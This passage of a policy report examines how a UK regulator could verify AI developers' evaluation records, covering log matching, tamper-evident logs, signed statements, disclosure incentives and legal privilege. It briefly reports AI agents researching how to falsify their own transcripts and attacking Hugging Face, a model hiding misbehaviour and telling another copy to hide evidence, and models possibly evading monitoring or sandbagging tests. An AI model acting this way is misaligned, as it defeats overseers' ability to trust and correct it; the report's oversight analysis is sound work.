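A regulator can do all of this without access to the model, but to repeat a test it needs the same version of the model, with the same tools and budget that the developer used. This is another reason for the index to record those details. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends reproducing a sample of internal evaluations, and comparing statistical signatures of the audited model and the one customers use to confirm that they are the same. According to the paper, such an audit should be able to detect cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice.

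A regulator that repeats a test and gets a different score has not proved that the developer's score was false. If the model had an even chance of solving each of the 40 hacking exercises, the scores from two properly run tests would differ by nine or more about one time in twenty. A regulator that got 17 where the developer had reported 21 would have learned little about whether the report was accurate. If it got 33, it would have good reason to ask how the developer ran its test.

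Repeating tests also requires the model to still be available, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face agents was not. A disclosure law would need to say how long developers must keep tested versions in a form that still runs.

The proposal roughly estimates that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months and relying mostly on the company's own statements would cost $300,000 to $600,000. One that sampled logs and reproduced tests over several months might cost $1 million or more. These sums are small for the companies concerned. The number of people who can do the work is probably a tighter limit than money. In the UK, many of them already work at AISI, which could run the repeat tests for a regulator.

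### Logs that nobody can quietly change

Matching files to logs works only if the logs are reliable. Tamper-evident logging makes later changes visible. Software calculates a short digital fingerprint from each log entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so if someone edits or deletes an old entry, all the later fingerprints stop matching. The developer could send the regulator the latest fingerprint each day, which would reveal nothing about the log's contents but would stop the developer from later rewriting the whole chain without detection.

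This protects records against later changes, but not against entries that were false when written or runs that were never logged. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, so the model under test must also be unable to access the logging software.

*Frontier AI Auditing* includes tamper-evident logging across all of a developer's systems only in its most demanding kind of audit, which it describes as infeasible until at least late 2027. Protecting the evaluation index alone would be a much smaller job, and a regulator could reasonably require it from the start.

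### Signed statements and staff accounts

Because some facts are never logged, a regulator can require a named executive to sign a statement that the index lists every evaluation begun between two dates, and that the company knows of no evidence contradicting its risk assessment. METR already asks developers for similar voluntary assurances. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an earlier checklist, for GPT-5, increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading.

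The value of such a statement depends on what happens if it is false. METR cannot punish a false answer, but a regulator could have that power. The executive would then have a personal reason to ask staff whether the index was complete before signing, and this check may be more useful than the signature itself.

It is not obvious who at a company would sign a statement that its records are complete and accurate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from other high-risk industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit, so an executive at one of those companies might have nobody independent of the test team to ask about the records. The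 scores reflect what the companies had published, and some may do more in practice.

Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead in reports on internal use, partly because a written report can be held against them if its claims later prove false. McCaslin and colleagues are less trusting and point to the drug company Merck, which they say purposely obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A written record deters a company from misleading only if it expects someone to find the contrary evidence, so signed statements work best alongside the log checks.

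Staff can tell a regulator things the documents leave out, such as why a colleague discarded a run or that a test was never entered in the index. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends interviews with people across safety, security, policy and product teams, protected channels for whistleblowers and, for the strictest audits, rewards for reporting hidden computing. But only a few people may know about a particular test, which makes an informant easy to identify. Most of them also work in the United States, and California's protection for employees who raise concerns may not cover someone who contacts a British regulator. A lack of reports from staff is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

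### What stays out of reach

The table sets out which checks require access to the model and what each one can miss.

| Check | Needs the model? | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of evaluations | No | Discarded runs, old versions, small budgets | Anything the developer leaves out |
| Matching against logs | No | Runs missing from the index | Runs on systems without logs |
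| Random sample of log entries | No | Omissions that affect a fair share of runs | A single deleted run |
| Re-scoring transcripts | No | Cheating, faulty tasks, convenient scoring rules | Abilities the test never drew out |
| Repeating tests | Yes | Unrepresentative scores, weak elicitation | Faults in versions that no longer exist |
| Tamper-evident logging | No | Edits and deletions after the event | Entries that were false from the start |
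| Signed statements | No | Little directly, but they make someone answerable | Facts the signatory does not know |
| Staff and whistleblower accounts | No | Informal tests, objections, reasons for decisions | Whatever staff do not know or dare not report |

If the index lists no test for an obvious danger, the regulator can ask why, but it cannot obtain results from a test that was never run. Checking records also does not remove a developer's temptation to avoid such tests.

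Tests outside the logged systems are nearly as hard to detect. A contractor might run them on its own machines, or a team might use a cloud account unknown to the regulator. Compute accounting is better suited to finding large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks, than evaluations, which can use very little compute. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber test for $50, and a run that small would be almost invisible in the accounts of a company that spends billions on chips.

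Records that a developer keeps honestly and discloses in full can still miss misbehaviour that the model concealed. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid its misbehaviour, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide the evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. It would worry more if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR considers it impossible to check for this in the usual tests before release, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

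## Would compulsion lead developers to test less or write less down?

Compelled disclosure cannot reveal the results of tests that a developer never ran. A developer that expects to hand its results to a regulator may choose not to run some tests, or may tell staff to discuss the results without writing them down. Economic theory gives some support to the worry about less testing, though its assumptions only partly fit frontier AI. There is better evidence for the worry about unwritten results, but most of it comes from outside AI.

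### Why a seller might prefer not to know

A law that makes a seller publish its test results can leave buyers less informed by discouraging the seller from testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) models a seller that can test its product for free and buyers who cannot test it at all. In this model, the seller avoids testing only if disclosure is mandatory. Without the law, buyers know that a silent seller could have tested at no cost, so they suspect that it did and disliked the result. The seller therefore does better to test and publish. With the law, buyers take silence to mean only that the seller has not tested, so they have no reason to assume the worst and the seller can safely stay ignorant.

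Testing frontier models costs money, and that changes how compelled disclosure affects testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that do not know how harmful their products are but can pay to find out. The cost varies between firms, and buyers cannot see which firms have paid it. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish good results and withhold bad ones, because buyers cannot distinguish it from firms that never tested. Mandatory disclosure removes that option, so testing is worth less to the firm and fewer firms test.

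An example from the paper's appendix shows the size of the effect. Nine in ten buyers value a product at £5, and the rest value it at £7. The product costs nothing to make and does each buyer either £4 of harm (80% chance) or £6 (20% chance). The firm pays no compensation. The table gives the firm's average profit per potential buyer. The voluntary row extends the example by assuming that a quarter of firms test.

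| Disclosure rule | Profit if the firm tests | Profit if it does not | Value of the test to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 90p | 50p | 40p |
| Mandatory | 82p | 60p | 22p |

Mandatory disclosure almost halves the value of the test, partly because the firm can no longer hide bad results and partly because buyers stop suspecting firms that have not tested. But the test is still worth something, and Polinsky and Shavell prove that this is always true in their model. A firm that can test for less than 22p per potential buyer will do so whether or not disclosure is mandatory.

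Whether society loses depends on how the test's value to society compares with the firm's incentive to run it. In this example the test is worth 18p to society, so even mandatory disclosure leaves firms with more than enough reason to test. Polinsky and Shavell expect that firms will more often have too little reason to test, because a firm usually captures only part of the benefit of better information. When demand falls in a straight line as price rises, the firm captures exactly half. They conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. They add that the government should require disclosure if it could perfectly control how much firms find out.

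The economic model only partly fits frontier AI. Its firms disclose to buyers, whereas a notice would send results to a regulator, which could keep them confidential. The developer would then lose sales only if the regulator published the results or restricted the AI system. Voluntary disclosure has an advantage in the model because more good news reaches buyers, but a safety regulator mostly wants the bad news. The model's firms also cannot make a product safer after learning how harmful it is. A frontier developer can retrain its system or add safeguards, which gives it a reason to test that those firms lack. The public also loses more than in the model when a developer skips a test, because the results could have led to a safer system.

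### Liability, insurance and penalties for silence

Liability for accidents can also affect how much companies test. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises the results of Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). If companies must pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were, they find out as much about the risks as society would want. If they pay only when they were careless, how much they find out depends on how the rule defines carelessness, including whether it counts a failure to find out. This work concerns liability, not disclosure, but it suggests that a law can encourage companies to investigate risks by penalising them when they don't.

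Polinsky and Shavell find that disclosure rules make no difference when companies pay for all the harm they cause, because buyers who expect full compensation do not care about the risk. This result would not hold for the worst harms from AI, which could cost more than any company could pay.

The companies in Shavell's model have no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance and find that information can have a negative value to a company even when it is free. A company that does not know whether its activity is dangerous can insure at an average price, but one that finds out risks bad news that would raise its costs. Their analysis can also describe regulatory standards backed by fines. It does not apply to sanctions an insurer cannot cover, such as an order to delay a release, which a frontier developer would probably fear more than a fine.

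Heavier penalties for nondisclosure can also reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who owes buyers damages for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of discovery rises, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent. A regulator's fine does not go to customers, so the result probably does not apply to information notices.

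### An illustrative calculation

Invented figures make the conditions easier to see. Suppose a test costs a developer £2 million and has a 10% chance of finding a danger. Finding the danger is worth £50 million to the developer, because it can fix the model before an accident brings lawsuits and drives customers away. The test's expected benefit is therefore £5 million, which is £3 million more than it costs, so the developer tests.

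Now suppose the law requires the developer to disclose any danger it finds, and that disclosure costs it £40 million in delays, extra safeguards and penalties. Finding the danger is then worth only £10 million, and the expected benefit of testing falls to £1 million. That is less than the price of the test, so the developer does not run it, the regulator receives nothing, and the danger stays in the model.

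A duty to test can reverse this. If the regulator has a 20% chance of catching a developer that skipped the test and can fine it £10 million, skipping costs £2 million on average. Running the test costs only £1 million on average, so the developer runs it.

The first result holds only if disclosure is expensive. If disclosure cost less than £30 million, the developer would test even without a duty. For a developer that already reports its results to the EU's AI Office, the extra cost of a UK notice may be well below £30 million.

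The developer's decision also depends on how likely the test is to find the danger. With a 25% chance, the expected benefit after disclosure would be £2.5 million, and the developer would test. As long as finding a danger is worth more than disclosing it costs, compulsion mainly discourages tests that are unlikely to find one. In AI, these might include tests for an unlikely but catastrophic ability, which a safety regulator would particularly want developers to run.

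The same reasoning applies to effort within a test. A developer might run the 40 hacking exercises once, decide not to pay for the elicitation that would raise the score from 9 to 21, and still have tested the model and disclosed everything it found.

### What lawyers tell companies not to write

Companies have reasons to avoid written evidence of danger even without a disclosure law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a guide from the legal publisher FindLaw warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may later help the other side in a lawsuit. It also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 American case that Ford lost after its staff had discussed risks in writing. The paper concludes that companies will tend to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them. This is an argument from incentives, and the paper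 does not measure how often companies do this.

Better evidence comes from how companies respond to cyber attacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. Companies often let outside lawyers run the response to a breach, partly so that legal privilege can keep the findings out of later lawsuits. The lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations for improving security, and limited what the investigators wrote and who in the company could read it. The people who had to fix the network could therefore know less about the breach than the investigators did.

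This study is the closest parallel to a developer's test results, because it concerns technical findings that a company needs and an opponent could use. However, the interviewees were not a random sample, so the study can't show how common the practice is. The lawyers mostly feared private lawsuits in the United States, which can cost far more than a confidential request from a British regulator. The companies also kept investigating, though they recorded less.

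Google went further by letting messages disappear. In March 2023 James Donato, the federal judge in an antitrust case over Google's app store, found that the company had failed to preserve internal chats it had a duty to keep as evidence. One-to-one chats were deleted after 24 hours unless an employee turned on the setting that saved them, which Google left to its staff to decide. The judge later allowed the jury to assume that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found against the company. In a separate case over internet search in 2024, Judge Amit Mehta criticised how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail but did not impose sanctions.

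These cases involve Google, which owns the frontier developer Google DeepMind. But they concerned discussions of competition and do not show that anyone deleted safety results or skipped a test. A regulator should take them as a warning about staff messages, which may be the only record of why a team discarded a run or who objected to a release.

The evidence that scrutiny reduces testing itself is weaker. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) write in *A relationship and not a thing* that companies can benefit from not knowing what harm their products cause, because courts can hold them liable for ignoring known or foreseeable dangers. They also describe the release of the Facebook Papers, internal documents that included research on how Instagram affected young users. Researchers feared that public criticism would discourage Facebook from doing such research and from sharing data with outsiders.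 This was a prediction, and the paper has no figures on how much research Facebook did before and after the release.

### What developers have done so far

Frontier developers have not obviously stopped testing or keeping records as disclosure laws have taken effect. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI still had the transcripts and the agents' messages for outside investigators to read. OpenAI warned about Astra in August, five days after the European Commission gained the power to demand developers' records.

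This is limited reassurance, because it comes from one company and from tests that the public knows about. Outsiders could not tell if a developer had quietly dropped a test. The developer's own board might not know either if the company has no internal audit, and most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed appeared to have none.

If developers had to keep an index of every evaluation they began, the regulator could see whether they were testing less. Parliament could require the first index to cover the year before the law took effect, to give the regulator a baseline. The number of tests could fall for other reasons, such as staff retiring tests that every new model passes, so the regulator would also need to check which kinds of test had disappeared and whether developers were spending less on elicitation.

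Evidence from the UK suggests that compulsion can improve what companies write. Snap, which was legally required to write risk assessments, produced fuller ones after Ofcom and the Information Commissioner demanded its records. Metcalf and colleagues similarly argue that European data protection law, by requiring companies to explain automated decisions to the people affected, obliges them to keep records they might otherwise avoid.

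If compelled disclosure discourages testing, the effect should be stronger under California's SB 53 than under the EU's rules. SB 53 requires summaries of developers' tests but sets no standard for the tests themselves, whereas the EU also requires developers to test. The effects of the two laws would be hard to compare, though, because both apply to many of the same companies.

### Tests that developers need anyway

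A common reply is that developers test their models for their own reasons, which is convincing for tests with commercial value. Engineers also learn from the hacking exercises how well a model writes and repairs code, a skill customers pay for. Suppose this knowledge is worth £2 million to the developer whether or not the test finds a danger. In the illustrative calculation, the test then leaves the developer £1 million better off on average even with disclosure, so the developer would run it without a legal duty to do so.

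Few customers want to know how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen, or whether it deliberately underperforms when it detects that it is being tested. Developers run such tests partly to protect their reputations and partly to meet the commitments in their own safety policies, but a company can weaken these incentives by revising its policy. Compulsion would therefore probably do little to discourage tests of general ability, but more to discourage tests that serve only to find problems.

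Outside testing also changes the calculation. Suppose an outside body had a 50% chance of discovering any danger, but only after release, too late for the developer to gain the £50 million. Suppose also that the discovery would cost the developer the same £40 million as disclosure. Not testing would then cost the developer £2 million on average, as much as the fine did, so it would prefer to run the test itself. Outside tests before release could have the opposite effect, because a developer that expects AISI to find the problem in time to fix it might skip its own £2 million test and wait for AISI's result.

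### Duties to test, record and keep

A duty to test answers the theoretical objection most directly, but the regulator has to say what counts as a test, and such rules can be narrow. Polinsky and Shavell note that American manufacturers had to check that a bicycle's brakes would stop a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not a heavier one, and that a mattress resisted a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke was poisonous. AI tests go out of date much faster than brake tests, so a fixed list would soon direct developers towards dangers that the regulator already understood. A law could instead require tests for named kinds of harm, with a minimum standard of elicitation that the regulator updates.

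Even a good duty to test may not produce a record. Suppose the developer in the illustrative calculation can run the test without writing anything down. It then has nothing to disclose, but its engineers have to work from memory, so finding the danger is worth £35 million instead of £50 million. The table shows the average value of each choice to the developer, in millions of pounds. In the last two rows, the regulator treats an unrecorded test as no test and has a 20% chance of catching a developer that doesn't test or doesn't record its test.

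| Rule | Test and record | Test without a record | No test | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | +3 | +1.5 | 0 | Test and record |
| Disclosure only | −1 | +1.5 | 0 | Test without a record |
| Disclosure, with a £10m fine for having no recorded test | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | Test without a record |
| Disclosure, with a £15m fine for having no recorded test | −1 | −1.5 | −3 | Test and record |

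The £10 million fine was enough to make the developer test, but it is not enough to make it keep the results. On these figures, that takes a fine of more than £12.5 million. The second row also resembles what Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found after cyber attacks, where companies still investigated but wrote less down.

Avoiding a record is harder in AI testing than in a breach investigation. A test of an AI agent normally saves a transcript as it runs, so someone would have to delete the file or switch off the logging to avoid leaving one. Judgements are easier to leave out of the record, because staff can agree in a meeting that a score is probably too low and write down only the score. A duty to record should therefore cover the reasons for discarding runs, disagreements about results and the grounds for a release decision. It will never capture every conversation, and staff who know a regulator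 may read their messages will probably choose their words more carefully.

A duty to keep records should start when the developer creates them, since a notice that arrives months later cannot recover a deleted chat. It should also cover messaging services that delete messages by default, as the Google cases show. Keeping everything forever would be expensive and would create a store of dangerous material, including detailed transcripts of successful attacks, that thieves could target. It would be more practical to keep records for a fixed period after a model is withdrawn, and for longer if they are connected to an incident.

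A regulator can also enforce these duties without fines. In Matthews and Postlewaite's theory, a seller can safely stay ignorant because buyers accept that an untested product may be fine. A regulator can instead treat a model as having a dangerous ability until the developer produces evidence that it does not. A developer that skips the test is then certain to face restrictions, and the regulator does not have to catch it. The same principle lets a jury assume the worst about missing messages. This approach works only for dangers the regulator has thought to ask about, and the regulator would still have to check the quality of the evidence, because a developer might respond with a weak test that finds nothing.

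### Limits on punishment

Disclosure is costly partly because developers fear punishment, and a law could reduce that cost by limiting how a regulator uses what it receives. Suppose that £25 million of the £40 million cost comes from delays and extra safeguards, and £15 million from fines and other penalties. If the law barred the regulator from using disclosed results to impose those penalties, disclosure would cost £25 million. The test would then be worth £0.5 million to the developer on average, so the developer would run it even without a duty to do so.

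The £25 million should stay. When a developer finds that its model is dangerous, the public wants it to delay the release or add safeguards, and a promise to prevent either would defeat the purpose of disclosure. A limit on punishment should therefore leave the regulator free to restrict a model, and should not protect a developer that lies, destroys records or knowingly releases a model it has found to be dangerous. A UK law would also do little about lawsuits in American courts, a large part of what companies' lawyers fear.

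The calculation so far leaves out the possibility that a developer finds a danger and hides the result. Suppose the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering this, after which the developer must pay the £40 million it tried to avoid plus a fine for hiding. Disclosing the result would cost £40 million for certain. Hiding it is cheaper on average unless the fine is at least £160 million, which would bring the total to £200 million, 20% of which is £40 million. Ofcom's £1.875 million fine for TikTok is far below this, though the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover could exceed it for a large developer.

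Limiting punishment lowers the fine needed to make honest reporting financially worthwhile. If all developers are spared the £15 million in penalties, including those the regulator catches hiding results, the fine for hiding must be at least £100 million. If only developers that report promptly are spared, it must be at least £85 million. Protecting prompt self-reporting therefore works better than a general limit on punishment, because a developer that stays silent loses the protection.

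The law would have to define "prompt" with a deadline, as California does for critical safety incidents. The deadline should run from when staff first see a worrying result. If it ran from when executives formally accepted the result, a developer could gain time by delaying the meeting. A developer could also hide a serious finding among hundreds of minor ones and still claim protection, so the protection should cover only reports that explain why a finding matters.

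Better detection reduces the necessary fine much more than protecting self-reporting does. If checks against computer logs raised the chance of discovering a hidden result from 20% to 50%, the fine needed would fall from £160 million to £40 million without that protection, and from £85 million to £10 million with it.

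## Which records could a developer withhold as legally privileged?

A developer could withhold some of its test results under legal privilege. Privilege lets a company withhold certain confidential communications with lawyers, or made for litigation, even from a regulator. English courts do not weigh it against the public interest in disclosure. But privilege protects communications and not the facts behind them, which limits the records a developer can withhold.

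### Advice from a lawyer

Legal advice privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. This includes in-house lawyers when they give legal rather than business advice. The privilege does not cover communications with third parties, according to Reed Smith's *The law of privilege* (2018).

English law takes a narrow view of who counts as the client when a company seeks legal advice. The main case, *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), arose from the collapse of the bank BCCI. The Bank of England had set up a small unit to deal with the official inquiry and to take advice from the law firm Freshfields. The Court of Appeal held that only this unit was the client, so documents that other Bank staff had prepared for the lawyers were not privileged. The court thought the same would apply to a note written by the Governor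 himself.

In *SFO v. ENRC* (2018), the Court of Appeal took this to mean that a lawyer's communications with an employee are privileged only if the employee is tasked with seeking and receiving legal advice. The court left any change to the Supreme Court, with apparent reluctance according to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal decision in ENRC* (2018).

Suppose an engineer emails the developer's lawyer to explain why she discarded two runs of the hacking test. In England, legal advice privilege does not protect her email unless obtaining legal advice is part of her job. In the United States it probably would be protected, because *Upjohn* (1981) extended the privilege to lawyers' conversations with lower-level staff. An American developer could therefore tell its engineers, in good faith, that such emails are privileged. In the *RBS Rights Issue Litigation* (2016), the bank wanted to withhold notes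 of interviews with its staff, and the High Court refused to apply American privilege law. An English court would therefore probably apply the English test to a UK notice as well.

### Documents made for litigation

Litigation privilege covers communications with third parties and with any employee. It applies only if adversarial proceedings, such as a lawsuit or prosecution, are reasonably in prospect and are the dominant purpose of the communication.

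*SFO v. ENRC* shows how far this can reach. In December 2010 a whistle-blower alleged corruption at a Kazakh subsidiary of ENRC, a mining company. ENRC hired lawyers, who took notes of about 184 interviews, and forensic accountants, who reviewed its books. The Serious Fraud Office, which investigates and prosecutes serious fraud and bribery, wanted this material. The High Court ruled that almost none of it was privileged, partly because no prosecution was in prospect when ENRC created it.

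The Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that a prosecution was reasonably in prospect when the investigation began in April 2011, even though ENRC did not yet know whether the allegations were true. ENRC also wanted to improve its compliance, but the judges pointed out that companies comply partly because of the threat of criminal law. They held that the dominant purpose was to resist or avoid prosecution, so litigation privilege covered both the interviews and the review of the books (Squire Patton Boggs, 2018).

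In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1980), the House of Lords held that an internal report into a fatal railway accident was not privileged because litigation was not its dominant purpose. The report served safety and litigation equally, and railway officers wrote such reports after every accident, whether or not they expected a lawsuit.

A frontier developer resisting a notice would cite *ENRC*, and the regulator would cite *Waugh*. The developer would first have to show that litigation was "a real likelihood rather than a mere possibility" when it made the document. A general fear of being sued over AI would not be enough. A routine request from a regulator would not be enough either, because the *ENRC* judges doubted that every expression of concern by the Serious Fraud Office would amount to adversarial litigation.

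### Why a notice does not override privilege

In *Morgan Grenfell* (2002), a tax inspector demanded documents that included a bank's legal advice on a tax avoidance scheme. The House of Lords held that privilege is a fundamental right, which a statute can remove only by express words or necessary implication. The tax legislation contained neither, so the bank could withhold the advice.

The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, later tried to get round this principle when it investigated the audit of the retailer Sports Direct and demanded documents from the retailer, including privileged ones. The High Court ruled that the company had to hand them over, but the Court of Appeal reversed this in February 2020. The Financial Reporting Council (2020) accepts that the recipient of its notice need not produce privileged documents. The audit regulations already excluded them, as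 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Important decision on privilege in a regulatory context* (2020) explains. Lady Justice Rose also rejected the idea that showing a privileged document to a regulator might not infringe privilege, according to Legal Futures' *No special rules allowing regulators to override LPP*.

Other regulators face the same limit. Under section 413 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, nobody can be required by the Act to produce "protected items", a statutory version of privileged communications. Ofcom's notices under the Online Safety Act cannot require privileged information either. Mondaq's *UK Court of Appeal finds that privilege affords protection against regulators requests* lists only two exceptions to privilege: a statute that modifies or removes it, and communications for a criminal purpose.

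Parliament could expressly give an AI regulator access to privileged documents, but that would probably be a mistake. The *ENRC* judges warned that if companies had to reveal what their lawyers uncovered, "the temptation might well be not to investigate at all" (Legal Futures' *CA upholds role of privilege in company investigations*). Their warning is a prediction, but it fits evidence from cyber attacks that companies write less down when they fear disclosure. The regulator would also gain little, because most of the records it needs are not privileged.

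### Five documents in a developer's files

| Document | England | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Routine capability test | Not privileged | Not privileged |
| Red-team exercise commissioned through counsel | Privileged only if litigation is in prospect and is the main reason for the exercise | Easier to protect if counsel needs it to give legal advice |
| Post-incident investigation | Lawyers' interviews and analysis may be privileged; existing logs are not | Similar, with wider protection for interviews with staff |
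| Lawyer's edits to a risk assessment | Edits that give legal advice are privileged; the versions before and after are generally not | Similar, but a judge may treat the edits as business advice |
| Transcripts attached to a lawyer's email | The email may be privileged; the transcripts are not | The same |

A developer runs the 40 hacking exercises to find out what its model can do and to decide whether to release it. It would run them whether or not a lawyer was involved, so copying the results to a lawyer does not make them privileged.

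Whether the developer can withhold the red-team report depends largely on timing. If counsel hires a contractor to attack the model's safeguards a month before release, when no dispute is expected, legal advice privilege does not cover the report, because the contractor is a third party. If customers have already sued over a safeguard and counsel commissions the attacks to prepare the defence, litigation privilege probably covers the report and the transcripts of the attacks. In that case, the regulator could ask AISI to attempt similar attacks.

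American lawyers have more room to claim privilege. Work that a consultant does to help a lawyer give advice can be privileged in the US, and documents made in anticipation of litigation have separate protection. IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* warns that involving counsel in ordinary testing does not make it privileged. It recommends keeping legal red-teaming apart from business testing, as the retailer Target did after a data breach by running one investigation for business purposes and a parallel one for its lawyers. A regulator should expect American developers to have read this advice and ask whether they also ran a business version of each legal exercise.

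The Hugging Face breach shows how an investigation's claim to privilege can change as events unfold. OpenAI's security staff began looking into their agents' behaviour on 5 July, after an outage and before the attack. Their purpose was presumably to fix the system, so under *Waugh* their records would probably not be privileged. Once the agents had broken into another company, lawsuits were a real likelihood, and an inquiry run by lawyers from then on could have met the *ENRC* test. The agents' transcripts and messages would not have become privileged in either case, because the agents produced them before any lawyer was involved.

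When a lawyer edits a risk assessment, the regulator can usually see what changed but not the advice behind it. Suppose the safety team writes that a novice "could probably" use the model to attack a small company, and the published version says this is "unlikely". The regulator can demand both versions, but not the lawyer's comments if they are legal advice. In *Jet2.com* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that such a communication is privileged only if its dominant purpose is to get or give legal advice. An email that sends the draft to a lawyer and four engineers for general comments would probably fail this test.

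Staff might also ask a chatbot to make the wording safer. In *US v. Heppner*, a New York federal court held in February 2026 that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant had not used it at his lawyer's direction (Williams Mullen's *AI tools legal advice and limits attorney client privilege*). An English court would probably agree, since legal advice privilege requires a lawyer.

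Transcripts attached to an email are the easiest case. DLA Piper's *Court of Appeal overturns FRC v Sports Direct* notes that a party cannot claim privilege over ordinary documents just because it attached them to privileged messages. Section 413 similarly protects an enclosure only if it was made in connection with legal advice or proceedings. The regulator should still ask for transcripts by run number, because answering a request for "the transcripts you sent your lawyers" could reveal what the lawyers were worried about, which would give the developer a better argument for refusing.

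### The Meta ruling and the exception for wrongdoing

Privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud, a rule English lawyers call the iniquity exception. It matters for AI developers because a lawyer who advises staff to soften a test report might be giving ordinary advice or helping to hide evidence.

Courts in Washington, DC and California have disagreed about which records are privileged. In October 2025, in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a suit under the District's consumer protection law, Judge Williams ordered Meta to hand over four documents from 2022 and 2023. In messages in those documents, Meta's researchers reported that its lawyers wanted them to remove findings that Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government enforcers could use them. The researchers also reported that the lawyers had tried to block or redesign research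 on harm to teenagers' mental health, and had advised on a presentation about harmful content.

Meta was already facing related lawsuits when its lawyers gave this advice. Williams assumed that the messages were privileged but found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, which was enough for the exception to apply. She did not decide whether Meta had done so. Meta replied that these were routine discussions between lawyers and their client (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

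Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026, and the DC Court of Appeals declined to intervene in July. The appeals court's decision is a limited endorsement of her conclusion because, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" it.

A federal court in California examined the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. According to *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026), the court accepted that advice to destroy evidence could lose its protection. But Meta confirmed that it had kept the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice, so nobody had destroyed anything. The court ordered Meta to produce those versions but let it withhold the advice. It added that its reasoning would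 fail if the earlier versions turned out not to exist.

A state court in Los Angeles also refused to apply the exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes the court's ruling that advice on the direction of future research, and on whether to publish findings, is privileged as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The two groups argue that the Washington ruling would expose any advice on reducing legal risk, including a lawyer's ordinary warning against careless wording. They represent companies that want strong privilege, but their objection to "obscuring liability" as a test is fair, since much good legal advice makes a company harder to sue.

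A party can also seek such advice without alleging wrongdoing, by arguing that it is business advice, which is not privileged. In August 2026 Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who is hearing four states' case against Meta, said that she regards a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice (Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026)). She added that a researcher could describe the original version of a report even if the instruction to change it was privileged. An English court might be less willing to treat the comments as business advice, because English law interprets "legal advice" broadly where a company faces legal risk.

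On the same facts, an English court would probably come closer to the California result. The Court of Appeal held in *Al Sadeq v Dechert* (2024) that a party relying on the iniquity exception must normally show that the wrongdoing more likely than not happened, a higher standard than probable cause. A UK regulator should therefore not count on the exception.

Saved versions of a report solve the problem only if an earlier version exists. If a lawyer persuades a safety team to cancel a planned biological weapons test, there may be no earlier report, and the lawyer's advice will probably stay secret. The regulator would see only that the index of evaluations has no entry for that danger. A legal duty to test would work better than arguing about privilege, because a developer that skipped the test would break the law whatever its lawyer advised.

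### Keeping the evidence outside privilege

If the law requires a developer to write a risk assessment for every model and an incident report after every serious failure, the developer cannot easily claim that it wrote them mainly for litigation. Similarly, the officers in *Waugh* had to write the accident report whether or not litigation was expected. The law should require the record to exist in a form the regulator can read, whoever drafts it, so that a developer cannot comply by having its lawyers write the only copy.

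The duty should also cover reasons for deleting training data. In a copyright case against OpenAI, the plaintiffs asked why it had deleted datasets made from pirated books. OpenAI first cited "non-use", then claimed that its reasons were privileged, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). The court granted the plaintiffs' request for more information only in part. Requiring engineers to log the reason before deleting a dataset would avoid most of this dispute.

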